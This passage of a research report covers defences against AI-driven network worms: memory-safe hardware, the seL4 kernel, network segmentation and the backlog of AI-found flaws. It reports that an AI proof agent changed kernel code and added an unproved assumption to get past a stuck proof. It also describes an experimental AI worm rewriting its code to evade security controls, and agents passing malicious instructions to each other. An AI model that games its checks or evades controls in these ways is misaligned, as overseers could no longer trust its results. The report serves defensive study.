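In the router example, a compiler could give the name a capability for exactly eight bytes, so that accessing a ninth would cause an error. CHERI compilers usually set the limits around the whole record unless a developer chooses the stricter setting, because some existing C programs move between a record's parts on purpose. SCI Semiconductor (2026), which makes CHERI chips, points out that the protection also covers C and unsafe Rust. CHERI can therefore protect a device whose maker has rewritten only part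 of the software.

Arm built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello and supplied boards to researchers and companies from 2022, with support from the British government. Before the boards arrived, Robert Watson and colleagues adapted about six million lines of desktop software to CHERI and had to change only about 1,500 of them (0.026%). They estimated that CHERI would have limited about three quarters of that software's past vulnerabilities. Microsoft estimated in 2020 that CHERI combined with other protections would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to it in 2019. Both estimates are based on past flaws, and neither team tested how attackers would adapt.

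Capabilities take up twice as much space as ordinary pointers, and programs need recompiling to use them. In early tests on Morello, a research chip from Arm, a standard set of programs ran about 15% slower, or about 6% slower once the researchers had worked around a weakness of the prototype. Arm has not put Morello on general sale.

The first CHERI chips for ordinary products are much smaller. CHERIoT, which began at Microsoft, is a version for microcontrollers, the simple processors in sensors, locks and household appliances. It adds reliable protection against use-after-free errors. *CHERIoT-Kudu* (Chisnall, 2026) states that the first design showed CHERI needs little extra silicon, but Chisnall is a director of the company selling the chips.

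That company, SCI Semiconductor, has taken longer than planned to bring its ICENI chips to market. In November 2025, CHERIoT (2025) announced a stable specification and expected mass production in the new year. CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) reported that the first chips were running on a development board in March 2026, at up to 250 MHz. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reported that SCI Semiconductor raised £5 million in September to expand production and had more than £2 million in orders. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips.

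The product developers can readily buy is Sonata, a board that imitates a CHERIoT chip using reprogrammable hardware. Even at £1 per ICENI chip, orders of £2 million would buy only two million chips, while about five billion IoT devices are sold each year. Microcontrollers of this kind also cannot run Linux or Android, so they cannot replace the processors in TV boxes and most routers. CHERI always requires a new processor, and few buyers will have one for years.

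### Attacks that need no memory error

A worm like the one in Toronto could still spread between perfectly memory-safe machines through default passwords and badly configured services. A processor's memory checks do not stop someone who logs in with the right password. Kimwolf's main way of spreading did not depend on memory errors either.

Logic errors also remain. These are mistakes in what a program is written to do, such as a forgotten permission check, and they don't involve misusing memory. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, made this point about Rust in 2026. The Linux flaws that have recently attracted the most attention were logic errors.

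AI makes these flaws easier to find. *rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) describes an AI-assisted search of open-source Rust projects that confirmed 63 flaws by reproducing each one in running code. Two were in the image-processing code of Chromium, the browser that Chrome is based on. The flaws included logic errors and inputs that made a program crash or slow to a halt. Some involved unsafe code, so a few memory errors are probably still hidden in Rust projects that nobody has searched this way.

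Side channels can reveal passwords and encryption keys without any forbidden memory access. Neither Rust nor CHERI prevents these leaks in general. Apple's measures mainly protect the memory tags and make one important type of leak harder to exploit.

With most of these defences, an attack that would have taken over a device crashes its software instead. That is a large improvement for a phone, which can restart the affected app within seconds. In a heating controller or a hospital pump, however, a crash may be dangerous, and a worm that cannot infect the device could still keep it out of action by resending the same data after every restart.

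## Containing a break-in within the device and the network

Signature checks and memory-safe code still leave attackers some ways in. Defenders can limit the harm from a worm that gets onto one device by restricting what it can reach, both inside that device and across the network.

### Sandboxes and the kernel beneath them

Least privilege means giving each program only the rights its job requires. A photo viewer needs access to the picture its user opened, but not to saved passwords or the network. In a sandbox, the kernel enforces these limits by refusing any request for a file, network address or hardware device that the program isn't allowed to use. Phones run each app in its own sandbox, and browsers do the same with the code that handles web pages. But on many home routers, every program runs with administrator rights, so a flaw in the settings page can give an attacker control of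 the whole router.

A sandbox fails if the kernel enforcing it has a flaw that the sandboxed program can reach. Guan and colleagues measured a 72% success rate for the Toronto worm when it exploited flaws that give an ordinary user administrator rights, the highest rate for any kind of attack they tested. The worm can often spread without those rights by downloading and running a program, but a strict sandbox can block that too.

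A hypervisor adds a second barrier by running several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Malware that controls one kernel still has to break the hypervisor to reach the others. Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the Toronto researchers put all their containment in the hypervisor and the computers hosting it, where the worm had no rights. On several occasions the worm did rewrite its code when an attack failed, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it was running on.

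### What the seL4 proof establishes

The seL4 kernel, which can also act as a hypervisor, has only about 10,000 lines of C, compared with 31 million lines of code in Linux. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always behaves as its specification requires. They believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. A program on seL4 can use only what it holds a capability for. These capabilities are similar to CHERI's, but they are implemented in software and cover communication channels as well as memory.

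*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three further properties that researchers have proved for suitably configured systems:

- Authority confinement: no program ever gains more rights than the system's access policy gives it.
- Integrity: no program can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.
- Confidentiality: no program can learn another's data through the kernel's stored state without permission.

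The proofs also rule out buffer overflows and several other common errors in the kernel, although the seL4 project warns that not every property holds on every type of processor.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to check by other means. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code, and correct hardware. They also assume that no other component misuses direct memory access, which lets parts such as network cards write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver for such a part could overwrite the kernel. Leaks through timing are outside the proofs altogether. These are real gaps, but experts can review a few specific pieces far more thoroughly than they can review all of Linux. Programs running on seL4 can still have flaws of their own, and the kernel only limits how far the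 damage spreads.

### The helicopter trial

DARPA tested this kind of isolation in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). In 2013 professional attackers hired by the agency broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. They gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

Engineers then rebuilt the software of the computer that handles the helicopter's communications and camera. They first moved the whole Linux system into one virtual machine on seL4, which added no security but made the next step possible. Next, they split the system into several isolated parts with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts, including communications and encryption, as small programs that did not need Linux. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, which still had its flaws. Boeing's engineers, who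 were not specialists in mathematical proof, did most of the work.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the attackers then spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. The agency let them start inside the camera's part of the system, with administrator rights there and all the source code and documentation, but they could not reach any other part. In February 2017 the engineers repeated the attack in flight with people on board, and added a virus on a USB stick. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew safely.

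This was a demanding test of containment because it began with a break-in that had already succeeded. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the argument from the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole helicopter was still informal, although DARPA describes the attackers as mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck. The captured camera could also send false data over its permitted channel, so the software at the other end had to check everything it received. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) presents a type of attack that threatens drones protected by the HACMS approach alone. The 2017 attackers also had no AI models to help them.

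The method has spread slowly to other products. DARPA has since applied it to satellites and self-driving trucks, and Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 into its software for uncrewed aircraft. Peterson and colleagues consider capability-based protection for electricity grid software by far the most urgent of their recommendations. Such systems suit the method because their parts and connections rarely change. The same is true of a home router, but not of a phone, whose owner often installs new apps.

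### AI and the cost of proofs

Proofs of this kind have been rare because they took so much labour. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model with only 7 billion parameters to prove theorems from the seL4 project, and it proved 51.67% of the 660 it was tested on. The best earlier result they cite was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems. In *VeruSAGE*, the best AI agent completed more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from Rust software. In both cases, people had already decided what to prove, which is a large part of the work.

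In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed Claude Code agents to prove properties of xv6, a small operating system kernel (6,657 lines) used for teaching. The project took 102 days from the initial idea. That is at most about seven person-months for the two researchers, roughly a thirty-fifth of the effort for seL4. The proof covers startup code, assembly code and direct memory access, which the seL4 proof assumes work correctly. Unlike the seL4 proof, it does not yet show that one program cannot spy on another.

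The work turned up 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel. After each edit to the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, so a device maker could patch a verified kernel without weeks of expert work.

The agents needed close direction, and the researchers' instructions came to about three times the length of their paper. One agent got stuck on a proof because of a kernel bug it had not noticed, then changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past the problem. Late in the project, the researchers asked whether everything was finished, and an agent replied that the theorem about surviving power failures was empty because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every failure. A proof checker will accept a correct proof of a useless statement, so people still have to read the statements.

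*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a similar limit. A coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including an implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verifying such code by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher and a small group of agents produced a machine-checked system, from application code down to processor design, in five weeks.

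Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to leave small kernels and hypervisors unproven. But Linux is more than 4,600 times the size of xv6, so the realistic option for a router is to do what the helicopter engineers did and confine Linux to a virtual machine on a small proven kernel. Many routers could receive this change as an update if their makers still issued updates. The simplest microcontrollers lack the hardware for virtual machines.

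### Limiting what a captured device can reach

Segmentation divides a network into parts, with a firewall controlling the traffic between them. Many firewalls allow any connection that no rule forbids, but one that denies by default allows only approved connections, so it can stop an attack that nobody has seen before. Guan and colleagues recommend going further with a "zero-trust" design, which checks who is making each request and what they may do, even if the request comes from inside the network.

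Copies of the experimental worm depended on the network to reach new victims, query their AI model, share stolen passwords and fetch the software packages they needed. At the start of each experiment, the model ran on machines outside the target network, so a firewall that denied outgoing connections by default could have cut off the first copy from the model before that copy attacked anything. An attacker could respond by sending the queries through a cloud service that the company allows.

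Device usage profiles apply the same idea to embedded devices, which usually need few connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, published a standard for these profiles in 2019, Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD). When a device joins the network, it gives the router a web address. The router downloads a file from that address, signed by the device's maker, that lists the connections the device needs. It then blocks all others. A light bulb might need only its maker's server and a hub in the house, so a worm that captured the bulb could not use it to attack a laptop.

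Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) works only if makers publish profiles of the network access their devices need and routers enforce them, and few home routers do. But a network's operator can assign a profile to an old device that does not announce one, so MUD is one of the few defences that can protect a device after its end of support. One updated router can protect every device behind it.

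Phishing-resistant logins, such as passkeys and hardware security keys, remove the passwords that a worm could steal and reuse. The device keeps a private key and signs a random challenge together with the website's address. A signature sent to a fake website therefore does not work on any other site, and a captured server holds only public keys, which cannot be used to log in. Malware can still misuse a session after the owner has logged in, and many automatic connections between machines still rely on stored passwords.

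The simplest measure is to give each device its own password at the factory, or to make the owner choose one. Since April 2024 the United Kingdom has banned shared default passwords on new consumer devices, but the ban does not cover devices people already had.

| Measure | What it would block in the Toronto worm | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Taking over the whole machine, installing a copy | Flaws in the kernel |
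| Segmentation | Finding and attacking machines in other segments | Attacks within a segment or on the firewall |
| Denial by default | Queries to a distant model, sharing of passwords, downloads | Traffic hidden in approved connections |
| Device profiles | Attacks launched from captured cameras and other simple devices | Attacks launched from computers and phones |
| Phishing-resistant logins | Reuse of stolen passwords | Sessions already open, software flaws |
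| No default passwords | Entry with a factory-set password | Every other way in |

Nobody has published a test of the worm against these measures, so the table is based on the worm's design. Guan and colleagues call their undivided network a worst case.

### A flat network and a divided one

In a flat network of 100 vulnerable machines, each machine can attack the other 99, so a worm can spread between 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of machines. Given enough time, it infects all 100.

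Dividing the machines into ten groups of ten, joined by one guarded gateway, leaves 45 pairs of machines that can connect directly in each group. That makes 450 pairs in total, 91% fewer than before. A captured machine can attack only the other nine in its group and the gateway, so the worm can infect at most ten machines if the gateway blocks it.

Gateways have to let some traffic through, and a worm may find a way to use it. Suppose the worm in one captured group has a 5% chance of getting through to any other given group. It then reaches 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 other groups on average, and each of those leads to at most another 0.45. The average total is at most

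1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.8 groups,

or about 18 machines. If the chance is 12%, each captured group leads to 1.08 others at first, and the formula no longer gives any limit below the whole network. The gateway does not have to be perfect, but it has to keep this number below one.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a related example in which AI agents pass malicious instructions to one another. Neither of its two classes of agent could sustain the spread alone. Traffic between the classes raises the growth factor to 1.092, and isolating them and controlling what they store lowers it to 0.381. The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows why a few forgotten connections between segments can undo much of the benefit of segmentation.

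A flaw in the gateway would be worse, because it would open all ten groups at once. If the chance of such a flaw is 5% and there are no other leaks, a break-in compromises an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5 machines, with a 5% chance of losing all 100. A small proven kernel would therefore be more valuable on the gateway than on any of the machines behind it.

### Filters across the whole internet

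Internet providers could similarly filter traffic between networks. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated how fast such filters would have to act and how widely they would have to be deployed. It modelled Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 web servers in 14 hours in July 2001. Most owners took 16 days to repair the flaw, so patching was far too slow to stop the worm.

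The simulation compared address blocking, which drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which drops any message containing a known piece of the worm. Moore and colleagues counted a filter as fully effective if, with 95% certainty, it kept infections below 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours. Even if every machine on the internet took part, address blocking had to start within 20 minutes of each infection to meet this standard, while content filtering could start up to two hours after the outbreak began.

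The 20 minutes follow from how the worm searched. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, and 360,000 of those belonged to vulnerable machines. It therefore needed about 4.3 billion / (360,000 × 10) ≈ 1,200 seconds to find a victim. Address blocking works only if it blocks each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. A content filter needs only one description of the worm to block every copy.

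Faster worms leave much less time to respond. For a worm making 100 attempts a second, address blocking had to start within three minutes to keep infections to 10%, and content filtering within 18 minutes.

The filters also had to cover nearly all routes. With content filtering on three quarters of customer networks, Code-Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest networks, which carry traffic for the others, kept infections below 5%. Against a worm making 100 attempts a second, filtering by even the 100 largest could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted, because the worm spread through the few routes they did not cover.

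AI-driven worms have spread more slowly so far. The Toronto worm produced about five generations in a week, so an automatic system might have had hours to block each captured machine. The copies that Air and colleagues tested took 30 to 60 minutes each, which is close to the limit for Code-Red.

### When every copy attacks differently

Content filtering loses much of its advantage over address blocking when a worm writes a new attack for each target. Moore and colleagues noted in a footnote that, in the extreme case, a worm that keeps changing its form would require a separate description for every infected machine, and content filtering would then do no better than address blocking. Encryption also limits content filtering, because a provider cannot read the contents of most of today's traffic.

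Some parts of an AI-driven worm may stay the same even when its attacks vary. The Toronto worm carried installation tools written by people, and it automatically added its own login keys to machines it captured. Defenders could search for both. The model's weights are also a large, recognisable file, unless the worm encrypts them in transit. Attackers could change all of these more easily than they could stop the worm from finding and contacting new victims, which is the activity behavioural detection looks for.

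One such method, which Jaeyeon Jung and colleagues published in 2004, tracks whether a machine's attempts to contact new addresses succeed. Ordinary machines usually get a reply, while a scanning worm mostly does not. Suppose 80% of first contacts succeed for an ordinary machine and 20% for a scanner. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the machine is scanning by four, and each success divides them by four. If the alarm is set to trigger when the odds have risen 99-fold, four failures in a row are enough, because 4⁴ = 256. In traffic recorded at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the method caught about 96% of scanners, and about 4% of the machines it flagged were not scanning.

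False alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms where infections are rare. Suppose an internet provider has a million customers, 100 of them infected, and its detector catches 96% of infected homes but wrongly flags one clean home in a thousand. It would raise 96 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The provider could reasonably slow down all the flagged connections or warn their owners, but cutting them off automatically would disconnect about ten clean homes for every infected one.

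An AI-driven worm might also avoid this detector. Each new copy of the Toronto worm received a list of the remaining targets from the copy that made it, so it had less need to scan. Moore and colleagues cite a proposal that could slow an ordinary worm by up to a factor of ten by limiting how quickly a machine may contact new addresses. This would not help much against a worm like Toronto's, which spent most of its time querying its model.

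Decoys avoid most false alarms. A company can set up a machine that nobody has a reason to contact, or leave a false password in a file, and treat any use of either as a sign of a break-in. The Toronto worm reused stolen passwords, so a planted one could have exposed it regardless of how each copy wrote its attacks. A worm might learn to avoid passwords that are too easy to find, but it would then miss some real ones.

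## Finding and repairing flaws with AI before attackers do

Containment limits what an attacker gains from a flaw, but the flaw remains until someone repairs it. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but maintainers have so far repaired only about an eighth of those that Anthropic has reported in open-source software. Most of the delay comes from steps that still depend on people.

### From a suspicion to a released patch

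People still choose what to search for flaws, but AI does a growing share of the searching. A language model usually starts by reading a program's source code and looking for places where data from outside could cause harm. It can also direct a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used the model GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a complete fuzzing lab in less than a day, a job they estimated would take at least several weeks by hand.

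A flaw flagged by a model may not be real, so the next step is to find an input that makes the program crash every time. Testers often use a special build of the program that stops at the first improper memory access, because many such errors would otherwise go unnoticed. AI can often produce the input and run the test without human help.

A reproducible crash proves that a bug exists, but someone who knows the project has to judge whether an attacker could use it. In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, described five "confirmed" findings from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), hours of checking showed that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

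Models also write patches. The system tests each patch by rerunning the input that caused the crash. It then runs the project's usual tests, because a patch can stop a crash by breaking the feature that contained the flaw. Tests cover only part of what a program does, so most organisations also want a person to check the change. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans customers' code and suggests repairs, requires human approval for every patch.

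If the finders do not own the software, they report the flaw privately to the people who maintain it. By convention, the finders publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. AI can draft the report, but the maintainers decide whether to accept a patch and when to release it, and every device must then install it.

### DARPA's contest

The AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, tested how much of this work AI systems could do without people. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, calls it the largest so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A patch took 45 minutes on average.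 Each successful task, such as proving that a flaw existed or patching it, cost about $152 in computing and model fees.

The official accounts give different totals for the flaws the organisers planted. In the presentation, the total is 70, which means the teams found 77% and patched 61%. DARPA elsewhere gives 86% and 68%, which are consistent with the total of 63 in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. By either count, the systems did much better than in the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37% and patched 25%.

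They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C, and supplied 11 patches, all for Java. The sample is small, but the lack of C patches is a concern for embedded devices, whose firmware is mostly written in C. The contest also left out later steps, such as getting a maintainer to accept a patch. DARPA then offered the finalists further prizes for working on important open-source projects, and by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

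### How many flaws companies have found and fixed

Google uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to write patches. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database library, that until then only attackers had known about. A month later the company listed 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found. By the time Google introduced CodeMender in October 2025, the system had contributed 72 patches to open-source projects over six months. Google's researchers reviewed each patch before submitting it.

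Anthropic's counts are more recent and much larger. Early in 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Claude Mythos Preview then helped Mozilla find and fix 271 in a later version. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners repair their own products privately, so outsiders cannot count their patches.

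Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first set of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
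| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the same pace, repairing those alone would take almost four years. The true backlog is somewhat smaller because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Many of the reports were also only weeks old, so maintainers had had little time to act on them.

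VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer fixes, 217, with only 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick explains that the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. That figure rose by 208 over the same two months. VulnCheck therefore understates the repairs, but even 629 is small compared with the number of reports.

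OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports far more repairs from the company's programme of the same name. By June 2026, its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. These totals cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's because they come from software owners checking their own code, and no outside party has confirmed how many of the findings were real vulnerabilities.

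Owners repair their code faster than volunteers can. Claude Security's customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic says they were faster largely because they did not have to go through outside maintainers.

### Too many reports for too few maintainers

Many open-source projects that companies and device makers rely on have very few developers. OpenAI notes that in 94% of the widely used projects studied by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, fewer than ten people wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

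A backlog forms before reports reach maintainers. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce its candidate flaws and write reports. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Those reports arrive sooner, but maintainers must do more of the checking.

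The firms' 94% confirmation rate overstates how useful the reports are. It covers only a sixth of all candidates, and a bug counts as valid even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers see no reason to fix it. The severity ratings are even less reliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories and the maintainers put only 51.3% there. If almost every finding is rated as severe, maintainers cannot use the ratings to decide what to repair first.

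Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that Stenberg's curl project published, the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves work, but attackers can read about a flaw as soon as the maintainers do, and a few of these flaws will turn out to be worse than they first seemed.

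Careful preparation makes reports more useful to maintainers. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, Trail of Bits engineers first ask a project's maintainers what help they need. They then reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and correct the severity before reporting it, and they help write the patches. In the first round, they worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of issues and got dozens of patches accepted. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports. The comparison is rough because KIberblick measured its own results and chose only 15 projects, but it suggests that many maintainers will act on a report they can trust.

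Funding could expand this work. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. The credits pay for use of Claude, but the scarcest resource is the time of people who know the code. OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues for sustained investment in the projects themselves.

### Who gains more from AI

AI helps attackers write exploits faster and defenders write patches faster, but it does less to speed up the installation of those patches. Halstead and Righetti therefore think that a more capable model would raise the risk of worms between about two weeks and three months after its release. They expect defenders to begin to benefit after perhaps 6 to 12 months, as software that AI had checked before release replaces older versions.

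That schedule suits phones and browsers, whose makers update them often. It is too optimistic for open-source components if thousands of reported flaws wait months for a patch. It also does not apply to devices whose makers no longer update their software.

Checking code before release is the defenders' clearest advantage, because attackers cannot search an unpublished program. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed three of them within days of the flaws entering the code. If every change were checked this way, few new flaws would last long enough for attackers to find and use them.

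Old code is harder to judge, because a search that finds nothing may mean only that the model has reached its limit, and a stronger model in an attacker's hands could still find flaws. Mythos Preview, for example, found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version. Mozilla's view that the number of flaws may be finite is encouraging, since every repair would then bring a program closer to having none.

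An attacker also needs only one usable flaw. Suppose a program has 50, and an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each one. If defenders repair 45, the attacker still has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of finding at least one of the remaining five. If they repair 49, the chance drops to 30%, so most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs.

Repair helps more if an attack has to pass through several programs. The attacker finds a way through three programs 58% of the time when each has five flaws left, but only 3% of the time when each has one. Repair therefore works best together with sandboxes and divided networks, which force an attacker to find several flaws.

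How much defenders gain also depends on whether they and attackers find the same flaws. If they do, defenders who search first can close the routes that attackers would have used. Two security firms have separately found the same critical flaw in PHP, the programming language behind many websites. Calif found it with an OpenAI model, and Wiz independently found both it and a second critical PHP flaw, according to the October update of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Anthropic's ledger also suggests some overlap, since about 23% of its 7,349 entries are labelled "duplicate", although some of these may repeat Anthropic's own findings.

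Overlap also makes delay more dangerous, because someone else may already have found a flaw that is still waiting in a queue. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. Those cases were harmless because the other finder was a defender.

Researchers disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an argument by Potter and colleagues that AI helps attackers more with an experiment by Balassone and colleagues, who found no significant advantage for attackers when defenders also used AI. Balassone is also a co-author of the 2026 paper. The experiment pitted AI agents against each other in 23 hacking contests. Defending agents patched a flaw 54% of the time, and attacking agents broke in 28% of the time. But the defenders' advantage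 disappeared once they also had to keep the service running and stop every intrusion. Real defenders have to do both, so the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

### From a published patch to an attack

A patch can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded 39.5% of the time and the ordinary GPT-5.5 26%. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used a simpler method to attack newly published flaws, looking up the available information about them.

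Open-source projects give attackers an additional opportunity because a repair often appears in the public code before it appears in a release. Sometimes the repair never reaches the older versions that people still run. The researcher Roi Nisimi calls these cases "backport gaps" in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). They used to be very hard to find, but AI has made it easy. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues such as these repairs into exploits before the official announcement (InfoQ, *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). A 90-day period of secrecy protects users only if no clue gets out.

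The time available to defenders was shrinking before AI could do this well. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those exploited in 2023. VulnCheck found that 32% of the vulnerabilities newly exploited in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published. Both figures cover only exploited flaws, and most published flaws are never exploited. ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* cites a Verizon report in which exploiting vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as the most common way to begin an attack.

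Keeping flaws secret at first can still give defenders time to prepare. According to OpenAI, maintainers, researchers and security companies worked on the PHP flaws for about two months before disclosing them in October 2026. PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while partners such as Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare protections. That effort would be hard to repeat for each of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has reported.

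VulnCheck is less alarmed. It has traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work, and found attacks using only two of them. This is good evidence that attackers do not exploit most published flaws, but we can infer little from it about the thousands that Anthropic has found but not published, because attackers may not know about them yet.

### What a head start buys

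Anthropic intended Glasswing to give defenders time to repair flaws before models of similar ability became generally available or reached criminals. After six weeks, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. After five months, they had patched 421 flaws of all severities, from a list of more than 26,000 candidate flaws. Companies working on their own products can use the time much better, as Mozilla did.

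Halstead and Righetti's respondents disagreed widely about how much a four-month lead would reduce the risk of worms. Such a lead would outlast the period of up to three months when Halstead and Righetti expect the extra risk to be greatest, so it would be useful for software whose makers can write a patch and get it installed within weeks. Four months of Glasswing would have yielded fewer than 421 patches for open-source software.

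Delaying a model's release doesn't give defenders much extra time if several companies reach the same ability at about the same time. The security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details needed to check (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives his view some support. In a simulated corporate attack with 32 steps, Mythos Preview finished three attempts out of ten and GPT-5.5 finished two, a difference that could easily be chance. No earlier model had finished any.

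Companies can let many more defenders use a model, without giving attackers direct access, by controlling what users receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the stronger successor model in the background and return only a patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask for an exploit. A list of flaws in someone else's code would still be useful to a criminal, so the provider has to check who owns the code.

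Such controls would no longer help much once someone released an open-weight model of similar ability. Some of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought such a release would cancel much of the benefit of early access. Repairs already installed would remain in place, but every unrepaired flaw would become easier to exploit. The length of the head start therefore depends on when the first capable developer publishes its weights, and cautious companies cannot extend it by themselves.

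## How long a fix takes to reach every device

A head start over attackers helps only if fixes reach devices before it ends. A browser update can reach half of the vulnerable computers in about two weeks, while businesses typically need about two months to fix half of their systems. A protection that needs a new chip takes years to spread. Some devices never get a fix, because their makers have stopped issuing updates or nobody remembers that the devices exist.

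### The stages between a patch and a protected device

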